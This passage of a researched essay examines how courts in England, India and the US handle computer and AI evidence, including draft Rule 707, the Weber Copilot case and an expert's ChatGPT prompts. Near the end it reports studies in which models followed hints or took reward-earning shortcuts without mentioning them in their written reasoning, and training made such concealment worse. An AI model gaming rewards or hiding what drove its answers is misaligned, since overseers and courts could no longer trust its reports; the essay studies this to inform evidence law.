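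Breath tests are an odd choice for that list because their results also come from a program, as the Alcotest's memory fault showed. Photographs are a better example, though modern phones also process their pictures heavily.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, instead proposed abolishing the presumption in Amendment 21 to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, covered anything "produced by or obtained from a computerised device or system", which would include both breath analysers and phones. A court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give the other side a fair opportunity to challenge the evidence.

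The House of Lords debated the amendment on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had met the minister beforehand. He got the impression that she was determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than legislation. "Maybe that is right," he said, but he asked her for further meetings to cover the admissibility of computer evidence as well as hearsay. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment without a vote and said that much would depend on the detail of the rules.

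The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, took up the subject on 1 May. According to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They then approved draft rules on sections 117 and 129, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's agenda described the aim as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". That aim is modest, because stricter compliance with section 129 would make prosecutors prove that the right data went into a system such as Horizon, but courts would still presume that the system had calculated correctly.

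The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not include the draft either. Those rules were made on 29 June, have mostly been in force since 5 October, and did not change the part on hearsay. At the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), members agreed that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers, which was still the law in late 2026, is also common law. If the same reasoning applies, rules could set what a prosecutor must disclose and when, but only Parliament or the appeal judges could remove the presumption.

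### Certificates in India

Arbuthnot also told the House about a letter from the minister on the law abroad. In France a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols, and in India evidence must go through a strict statutory process. He said that these countries were much more restrictive and that "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt".

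India's process closely resembles section 69. Its legislators borrowed the main conditions from an English civil statute of 1968 that the UK Parliament later repealed. Those conditions now appear in section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that replaced India's colonial Evidence Act in 2024. A party who wants to use a copy of an electronic record must normally supply a certificate that identifies the record, describes how it was produced, and addresses whether the computer was operating properly and, if not, whether the fault affected the record. India's Supreme Court held in 2020, under the old Act, that the certificate was mandatory unless the party produced the original device, and that a judge could order an unwilling company to provide a certificate.

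Saxena (2026), in *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence*, argues that India's new evidence law made significant changes, though some critics dismiss the country's new criminal laws as the colonial ones under Indian names. A person responsible for the device and an expert must now both sign the certificate. It must also give the record's hash value, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing one character of the file would almost certainly produce a different code, so a matching hash is good evidence that nobody has altered the file since the hash was first calculated.

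A hash would not have helped Misra, because it would have shown only that the printout matched the database, and the shortfall in the database was false. The statement about proper operation is more relevant, but the Indian statute lets people sign it to the best of their knowledge and belief. A Fujitsu manager who had never seen the error log could therefore have signed it in good faith.

The requirement is also a burden. Makhija and Sharma (2026) point out in *Unseen Burden Of Electronic Evidence* that phones, laptops, CCTV cameras, emails and cloud storage are now important sources for investigators. Copies from any of these may need an expert's signature.

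### Phone records and staged disclosure

The English rule committee's concern about cost is serious. Computer evidence is used in most kinds of prosecution, including rape and fraud trials and very large numbers of driving cases. If prosecutors had to call a phone company's engineer to testify every time they wanted to prove that one person had rung another, trials would take longer and some would collapse, often over records that nobody really doubted. Much of the data also comes from foreign companies that have little reason to answer questions about their software.

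In May 2026, a South African High Court considered phone records that prosecutors had presented without a witness from the network, Vodacom. According to *The witness you may not need* (2026), the court confirmed that such records may count as real evidence, like a physical object, rather than hearsay, depending on how they are created.

Phone records have an advantage over Horizon's accounts because millions of customers see their bills and complain about calls they never made, whereas a sub-postmaster who complained about Horizon became a suspect. But customers can't check everything investigators do with the data. In 2019 Danish prosecutors stopped using phone data in court for two months and ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases, after police discovered errors in software that processed the phone companies' records.

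Amendment 21 would not have required an engineer in every case, because it would have admitted evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. It did not specify what a defendant would need to know to make a reasonable challenge. In 2021, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists had proposed addressing this through disclosure in two stages. First, the party relying on a system would hand over its records of known errors, any audits, and an account of how it managed security and changes to the software. If these gave no cause for concern, the court could admit the evidence. If they revealed a fault that might matter, or if the party could not produce proper records, that party would have to prove that no such fault had affected the evidence.

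The first stage need not be expensive for a phone company, which could prepare one file on each version of its system and use it in thousands of cases. The second stage would be costly, but it would be needed only where someone had already found a reason in the records to doubt the system.

The proposal still depends on honest disclosure, which the Post Office already had a duty to provide. Under the presumption, a missing error log helps the prosecution because the defence has no evidence of a fault, whereas under Marshall's scheme the prosecution would then have to prove that the computer was working properly. Similarly, the European Union's new product liability rules let courts in civil cases presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. A company could still hand over an edited log, as the Massachusetts breath-testing office did with its calibration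 worksheets, and a court might not find out for years.

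## Should an AI conclusion be admitted without an expert?

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In American federal courts, by contrast, Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If the expert relied on an AI program, the judge examines that reliance too. But the rule covers expert testimony, so a party may be able to avoid it by not calling an expert.

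In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, described two ways to admit an AI conclusion without an expert. A party can call a lay witness (one without relevant expertise) who merely "pressed the button". For example, someone who ran a face-recognition search could report the result without knowing how the software works. Or the party can call no witness, because Rule 902(13) lets a written certificate authenticate the output of an electronic process. Either way, the software's conclusion might face less scrutiny than if someone who understood the software had testified.

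The authentication rules still apply, but they offer weak protection. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate output by describing the process behind it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does. Under Rule 702, the judge must be persuaded that the method is more likely than not reliable. A technician's testimony that a program has always worked well might meet the first standard but not the second. Critics say that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability, but repealing it may also carry risks. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay on how federal courts have used the rule since 2020, reports that a 2025 committee memorandum warned of possible unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence.

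The committee treats forged evidence separately. When a party offers a program's finding that two paintings are similar, everyone knows software produced it, and the question is whether it is right. A deepfake, a realistic image or recording fabricated with AI, is presented as something it is not. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how a party could produce that first evidence if the best fakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, replied that there may be other clues, such as which device the item came from. The committee has held the draft back partly because only 15 of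 the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that such a survey cannot count fakes nobody questioned.

### Two drafts of Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 for acknowledged AI output. It voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Under the draft, a machine's conclusion offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a witness would have to meet them. The committee's example was a malpractice case in which a diagnostic program reports that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A second doctor who gave that opinion in court would have to satisfy Rule 702, so the program's report should too.

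The public had from August 2025 to February 2026 to comment, and the committee then rewrote the draft.

| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Machine-generated" evidence, offered without an expert, to which Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave it | The same, but only for "a product of artificial intelligence" |
| Test | A cross-reference to Rule 702's four requirements | The same four requirements, written out: the evidence must help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of them |
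| Expert | No requirement to provide one | The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof |
| Notice | Nothing in the rule itself, only a discussion in the accompanying note | The party must give reasonable notice, or the evidence is inadmissible |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts of which a judge may take judicial notice |
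| Definition of AI | None | A machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set |

Capra had offered the committee three versions of Rule 707. The strictest would have required an expert at trial in every case, which would have left the rule with little to add to Rule 702. Another would have always required an expert to establish that the output was admissible, but not necessarily to testify before the jury. Members preferred the third, the compromise in the table. Capra thought that as the technology developed, validation studies might increasingly establish a system's reliability without an expert's help.

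Under the compromise, the jury might never hear from the expert, whose job would be to persuade the judge. Andrea Roth, who has advised the committee on the rule, understood the draft to allow the expert to do this in a written statement. The party could then present the output to the jury through the person who ran the system. In its draft note, the committee conceded that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The other side could also call its own expert or show that the system had produced contradictory outputs.

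The other side needs notice so that it has time to find that expert and, if possible, to test the system. Roth wanted judges to be able to excuse a lack of notice for good cause, since a defendant may not know before trial that such evidence will be needed.

A judge who takes *judicial notice* of a fact accepts it without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Federal judges already do this with distances from Google Maps. The new exemption is clearer than the old one in such cases, but Shapiro objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect other accepted technologies.

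The definition of AI, which the committee took from a 2020 statute, may be the redraft's weakest part. Read literally, it could include a thermostat, because a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. Yet it might not include DNA software such as TrueAllele, whose likelihood ratios are not obviously predictions, recommendations or decisions. Roth had suggested the term "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That term fits the problem better, because the danger comes from presenting a computer's conclusion with no one to question about it. The conclusion needs testing whether the program learned its rules or a programmer wrote them, although the way to test it differs.

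### Overbroad, premature or an invitation?

The first draft attracted 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation observed that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence (WLF 2026). The condition about Rule 702 would have kept most printouts outside the rule, since a printed email is not an expert opinion. But lawyers would still have had to argue about borderline cases, and the redraft does not end those arguments. Shapiro noted that many tools commonly used in court combine AI with other technology.

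The Justice Department also thought the rule premature. Shapiro said that the problem of litigants offering AI evidence without an expert had not yet arisen, and that judges could already require an expert under their general powers to manage a trial. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, answered that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Both could be right about what they had seen, because most federal defendants plead guilty, and an AI conclusion can influence those cases without any judge ruling on its admissibility.

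Not all defence lawyers agreed with Owens on timing. In its comments, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) welcomed the committee's interest but asked it to "pause before adopting" the rule.

The most serious objection was that a rule setting out how to admit an AI conclusion without an expert might lead more lawyers to try it, even though the rule was meant to control the practice. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the rule would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less". Roth replied in a letter to the committee that "the status quo already allows this".

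Roth's example was Cellebrite, a tool that police use to extract data from phones. If it merely copies a phone's messages, the copy may need no expert. But the software can also analyse the messages, for instance to identify the owner's key contacts. Roth told the committee that under the current rules, a judge could admit that analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. Her point answers the claim that the new rule would create this loophole, but not the worry that the rule would alert more parties to it. The redraft addresses that worry better than the first version did, because a party that avoids calling an expert at trial would usually still need one to satisfy the judge.

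Some critics wanted separate standards for machines. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness objected to making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. Capra thought separate standards would cause trouble whenever an expert did testify, because the expert's opinion and the AI output behind it would face different tests. A judge could, for example, have to assess a radiologist's method under one standard and the scan-reading program under another.

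### The October 2026 meeting

The committee agreed in May to take both drafts to AI specialists and practising lawyers at its next meeting. One purpose was to decide whether either rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, which Lawyers for Civil Justice prepared for the meeting.

The committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also covered the warnings from OpenAI and Meta. The warnings concerned forgeries, so they strengthen the case for examining where a recording came from but have little bearing on Rule 707.

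By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project". Neither draft was in force at the start of December. The committee's parent body, which must approve drafts before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. The redraft of Rule 707 would need another round of public comment. Furman said in May that the deepfake rule could not take effect until December 2028, even if the committee published it that summer. A rule published in 2027 presumably could not take effect before December 2029.

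Utah adopted its own Rule 707 without waiting for the federal committee, and the rule has been in force since March 2026. But the states have not reached a consensus, as Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so a long federal delay leaves them without an obvious text to copy.

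### Explanation or a record of accuracy?

If the committee revives the redraft, it will have to deal with the accompanying note's difficult passage on AI processes that nobody can explain. The committee attributes the lack of explanation to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves, a misleading description of models whose rules emerge from training.

Under the note, judges should usually exclude the output of such a process because the party offering it has not shown that the method is reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

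Nobody can fully explain the individual results of most modern AI models. Judges who emphasised the first half of this passage would therefore exclude nearly all of them, including very accurate ones, while those who emphasised the second half would routinely apply the exception. The rule also ordinarily requires an expert to explain "how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", and a judge would have to decide whether an account of the training and the test results is enough.

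There is a good argument for insisting on a fuller explanation. Suppose a program identifies speakers from recordings, and its makers test it on people using their own phones. It does very well, but only because it has learned to recognise each phone's faint hum. If the culprit borrowed somebody's phone, the program will probably name the phone's owner. Its test results would make that answer look trustworthy, but an explanation of how it reached the answer would reveal the mistake.

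However, an explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, and the law does not demand complete explanations from people. The note compares unexplainable AI to an expert who relies mainly on experience. Such an expert must say how that experience leads to the conclusion, but a handwriting examiner cannot fully describe what happens in the brain when two signatures look alike. The most useful information about both the examiner and the program is how often they have been right when somebody could check.

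Validation is therefore the better basis for admission, provided the tests resemble the case. Even a partial explanation helps to establish whether they do. In the example of the hum, testers who had one would know to try the program on borrowed phones.

The rest of the note is more helpful to a judge deciding whether the tests were good enough. It covers whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances. It also covers what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to it. Several of these points came up in the disputes over STRmix and TrueAllele.

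### How many tests show a low error rate?

The note does not give a figure for a "low" error rate, and even a perfect test score can leave a surprising amount of doubt. Suppose the speaker-identification program makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests. Its true error rate might be zero, but it might also have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5 per cent of the time:

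(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 tests, *p* is about 1 per cent. A program with that error rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300. For larger studies, *p* is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

| Tests, all without error | Highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

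A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

The number of tests that could have produced a false match is often much smaller than the total in the study. A false match is the kind of error that would incriminate an innocent person. If half of the 300 tests compared two recordings of the same person, only the other 150 could have produced one, so the limit for false matches is 2 per cent.

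The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 recordings came from only 30 people, and the program tends to fail on particular voices, the study may be worth little more than 30 tests. Conditions matter too. If the recording in the case was made over a bad phone line, and only 20 of the tests used bad lines, those 20 are consistent with an error rate as high as 14 per cent on such lines. A perfect score on clear recordings does not lower that figure. And if the developer has retrained the program since the study, the results do not establish the current version's error rate.

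As with the Post Office's shortfalls, even a well-established error rate is not the same as the chance that a given match is wrong. If police compare the culprit's voice with recordings of 1,000 other people, a system with a false-match rate of 1 per cent will wrongly match about ten of them.

Demanding 30,000 tests for every use of AI in court would be unreasonable. A 1 per cent error rate may be tolerable in a civil dispute about the similarity of two paintings, where there is plenty of other evidence. The same rate would be much more troubling in a murder trial where a match was the main evidence. Under the redraft, the judge decides only whether the method is more likely than not reliable, so the jury would need to hear the limit as well as the perfect score.

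### Could the hearsay rule do the job?

Bellin would address the gap by changing the hearsay rule instead. At present, that rule generally stops a witness from repeating another person's claim, but not an AI system's. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements, so that judges would exclude them unless they fit an exception. Judges would not first have to decide whether the output resembled an expert's opinion.

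The committee thinks the hearsay rule is poorly suited to AI conclusions. Furman explains that the rule works by getting the person who made a statement into court for questioning, which is impossible with software. When a lawyer objects to a second-hand account of what Anna saw, the other side can often call Anna to testify, which gives the court better evidence. A hearsay objection to a chatbot's answer cannot produce better evidence this way.

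Judges could apply the hearsay rule to AI statements even though nobody can cross-examine a machine. They regularly apply it to people who cannot be cross-examined, including the dead, and exclude their statements unless there is some other reason to trust them. If they treated AI statements the same way, the inability to question the machine would be a reason for caution.

The hearsay exceptions pose a greater difficulty. Haub Advocacy, a blog at Pace University's law school, points out that most of them assume a human speaker. One exception admits what people say under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that they have no time to invent a lie. That theory does not apply to AI systems, which do not get startled. The most natural route would be the residual exception, Rule 807, which allows a judge to admit other hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To assess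 those guarantees, the judge would need to know how often the system errs and on what kinds of cases. Bellin's proposal would therefore need much of the same validation evidence as the redraft of Rule 707.

Treating AI output as hearsay would have some practical advantages, though. Judges and lawyers already know the hearsay rule well enough to apply it on the spot. Experts could continue to use AI tools, because Rule 703 lets them rely on inadmissible hearsay if other experts in the field would reasonably do so. But somebody would have to define artificial intelligence, and a broad definition could exclude useful evidence such as the Google Earth pin.

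The usual argument against applying the Confrontation Clause to machines depends on their output not being hearsay, so the change could also weaken that argument. It would not settle whether the Clause applies, because the Supreme Court does not let evidence rules determine what the Constitution means.

### An officer, a chatbot and a burglary

Suppose a police officer uploads the file on an unsolved burglary to a chatbot and asks who did it. The chatbot names a neighbour, Martin. At Martin's trial, the officer repeats the answer on the stand.

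Under the current rules, the officer can testify from personal knowledge about what appeared on the screen. The answer is not hearsay, and Rule 702 may not apply because the officer is not giving an expert opinion. The officer's testimony is probably enough to show that the answer came from the chatbot. A judge could still exclude the testimony under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value, and most judges would probably do so. But exclusion would be discretionary, and Bellin complains that no rule "squarely prevents" such testimony.

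The redraft of Rule 707 would prevent this only if it applied, and to decide that, the judge would have to ask whether Rule 702 would cover a person who read the same file and named Martin. It probably would if the chatbot had analysed the burglar's gait on a security video. If the chatbot had only read the witness statements and picked the likeliest suspect, a judge might see this as ordinary guesswork that needs no expertise, and the current rules would apply to the officer.

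If Rule 707 did apply, prosecutors would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the chatbot reliably identified Martin. They would struggle to find one, but they could try to show exceptional circumstances with a study in which the chatbot read 300 files from solved burglaries and named the convicted person each time. However, the chatbot's training data might have included news reports of those cases. The study would also count the chatbot as correct whenever it named someone who had been wrongly convicted.

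Bellin's scheme would deal with the testimony most directly. The officer would be repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that Martin was the burglar, so the judge would exclude it unless prosecutors showed that an exception applied. Prosecutors might instead say they were offering the answer only to explain why the police searched Martin's house. The judge would then have to decide whether the jury needed that explanation and whether jurors would use the answer only for that purpose.

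The police could use the chatbot's answer as a lead under any of these rules. If an officer lawfully searched Martin's house and found the stolen jewellery, the officer could testify about where it was, and Martin's lawyer could cross-examine the officer about the search.

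## Can a generative model be questioned about its answer?

Owen Weber believed his aunt had mismanaged the trust his father left him, because she had kept a house in the Bahamas for years instead of selling it and investing the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by working out what $250,000 would have become in a Vanguard index fund. He used the chatbot Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations. At the hearing in 2024, Ranson could not remember what he had typed, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked.

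In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) tested Copilot himself by asking it, on a court computer, what $250,000 in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answer was $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two other court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf thought that any variation at all cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a hearing on whether the relevant field generally accepts the method.

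Ranson's use of Copilot did not determine the outcome of the case. Schopf had already found that the aunt had not breached her duties, and he had other reasons to reject Ranson's figures. For example, Ranson counted damages from a date more than three years too early and left the house's eventual sale price of $485,000 out of his damages report.

The judge's question has only one right answer, so at least two of the three sums were wrong. But they differed by only about 0.3 per cent, and such a small gap could mislead a court more than a large one would. All three imply that the fund grew by about 8.65 per cent a year. If it had grown by 8 per cent a year, the right answer would have been about $862,000, and all three would have been more than $85,000 too high. The court could have checked the sums without a chatbot by doing the calculation from the fund's published returns.

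Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It replied "you bet", then recommended checking critical issues with experts. He inferred that Copilot's developers recognised the need for human supervision. That inference is fair, but the reply is not evidence of how often Copilot gets a sum wrong.

### Experts who rely on AI

Ranson had lost his prompt, but in a Texas lawsuit that went to trial in 2026, the other side obtained an expert's prompts, and they were damaging. An explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston had killed three people in 2020. The victims sued 3M, which maintained the factory's gas detection system, and 3M paid an engineer, Autenrieth, $90,000 to report on the cause. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), a lawyer for the victims noticed that one of his documents looked AI-generated. The lawyers paused his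 deposition (questioning under oath before trial) for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs.

The ChatGPT logs of 3M's expert witness ran to 350 pages. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* published a prompt in which he asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In another prompt, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported the victims' lawyers' claim that ChatGPT had written more than 80 per cent of his report. 3M tried to disqualify him, so the victims called him instead. Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* reported that he admitted ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his credentials. The jury held 3M 30 per cent responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M plans to appeal.

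Nobody needed to question ChatGPT to discredit this report, because the prompts showed that Autenrieth had specified the conclusion in advance. They did not show that the conclusion was wrong. An unbiased engineer might also have cleared 3M, but the jury could not learn that from this report.

Courts have tolerated some uses of chatbots by experts. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a professor's declaration because it cited articles that did not exist, but did not fault him for using AI in his research, as Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) notes. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) reports that the consequences of an expert's AI errors have ranged from a mild rebuke to complete exclusion. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*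 describes a New York federal case about an axe whose head came loose, in which the court allowed an expert who had asked ChatGPT about fixing a "hammer head to the handle". He had asked only after finishing his report, so his opinion could stand without ChatGPT's agreement and gained little from it.

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington State considered AI output that was itself offered as evidence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of a shooting that killed three people. The footage was blurry, so the defence hired a videographer to sharpen it with Topaz Video AI. Resch recounts in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that the videographer did not know what videos the program had learned from, or even whether it used generative AI. The prosecution's expert testified that the new version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the program had generated most of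 what a viewer would see.

The real objection was to how the program added pixels, not how many it added. Older methods of enlarging an image also add pixels, but they calculate each one from its recorded neighbours by a fixed formula that anyone can repeat. A generative program also draws on what similar scenes looked like in its training data, and could turn a dark smudge into a convincing hand, so a sharper picture is not necessarily more accurate. Resch cites a 2024 proof that as these programs' output becomes more realistic, the minimum uncertainty they can achieve about the real scene increases.

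The judge excluded the enhanced video, partly to avoid a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the model (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024). The jury saw the original and convicted Puloka. Cross-examination had shown that the videographer could not vouch for the added detail, but it could not identify which details were false.

### How a language model produces an answer

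A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. As Šekrst (2026) explains in *Who Put the I in AI?*, developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then train it on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better.

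Suppose a model has written "The investment would be worth $" and gives the next token a 60 per cent chance of being 949, a 25 per cent chance of being 948 and a 15 per cent chance of being 951. If the software draws at random according to these probabilities, the same question will produce different sums on different occasions. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest token. If *T* is the temperature and *p* is a token's original probability, its new probability is:

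*p*^(1/*T*) ÷ the sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all the tokens

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 81, 14 and 5 per cent, and close to zero the software nearly always picks 949. Lowering the temperature makes the answer more repeatable, whether or not 949 is correct.

Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary. Servers process many people's requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A chatbot that searches the web may also find different pages each time. Many chatbots can now pass a sum to an ordinary calculator program, which makes the arithmetic dependable, but the figures they pass to it can still be wrong.

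If a lawyer asks the chatbot why it gave $949,070.97, the software feeds the conversation back into the model, which generates more text in the same way. Nothing in this procedure makes the model consult a record of how it arrived at the first answer. The new text reads like an explanation and may be correct, but the lawyer cannot tell whether it is from the text alone.

A generative model can give a wrong explanation of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people describe addition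 in the text it learned from.

Šekrst proposes a test of whether a model's statement about itself is evidence of what it describes. The statement must really refer to the model that produced it, and the state it describes must have helped cause it. Šekrst tested small models' claims about consciousness, and none of the models met both conditions. Copilot's "you bet" has a similar weakness. If its training would have produced those words whether its error rate was 1 per cent or 30 per cent, a court can learn nothing about the error rate from them.

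People also give false explanations for their own choices. In a study the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason. A human witness's explanation therefore needs checking too, although the witness at least remembers making the choice.

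### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks more promising than a later explanation because the reasoning is part of the text the model uses to produce its answer, so it can influence that answer. But something else may have influenced the answer too.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, or the answer hidden in data attached to the question. When a hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per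 cent.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where hints pointed to wrong answers and those answers earned the reward. The model learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Those models are now old, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem remains and that training can make it worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model. As it went on, words associated with shortcuts became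 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a similar run where the penalty could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Anyone who judged the first model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. A vendor that trained a model to write reasoning that judges found reassuring might get the same result, even without intending to hide anything.

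Written reasoning is still useful to a court. Even at the end of Google's run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning. If the reasoning behind a valuation refers to what the client wants, the other side has good grounds to investigate. The absence of such a reference proves very little.

A court can also check reasoning on its merits. If Copilot had listed the fund's return for each year and multiplied them together, Weber's aunt could have compared each return with the published one. The calculation would be right or wrong whatever had happened inside the model. Checking works less well for a conclusion such as "the technician acted reasonably", because the model may be able to argue persuasively for either side. A litigant may also see only part of the reasoning, because vendors often show users only a summary.

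### Asking again

Rerunning a model is the easiest substitute for cross-examination, and it shows how much an answer depends on chance. If a model runs 100 times on a question with one right answer, and its most common answer appears 40 times, at most 40 runs were right. Widely scattered answers are therefore strong evidence against relying on any one of them.

Agreement among runs is much weaker evidence. Unlike witnesses who saw an accident from different places, the runs all use the same model and the same information, so they can all repeat the same error, as with the Google Earth pin. Running a second company's model helps a little, but it may have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

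Rerunning can also be abused. Suppose one run in twenty produces a damages figure that suits a client. An expert who runs the model 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one such figure, and 60 runs raise the chance to 95 per cent. The expert could then truthfully tell the court that the model produced the figure. For enhanced video, Resch advises defence lawyers to ask whether anyone made several attempts with different settings and, if so, why they chose the one they used.

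### Changing one thing at a time

Anthropic's hint experiment used a more revealing method, which a court's expert could copy. The expert would change only one detail of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. With Autenrieth's prompts, the obvious detail to change would be the instruction to show that 3M was not at fault.

Suppose ChatGPT clears 3M in 95 of 100 reports with the instruction and in 30 of 100 when asked only who was responsible. The instruction would then have raised the rate by 65 percentage points, give or take about 10. One run of each version would not have been enough, because the difference might have been due to chance. The test would be strong evidence that the wording mattered, but it would not show whether 3M was at fault.

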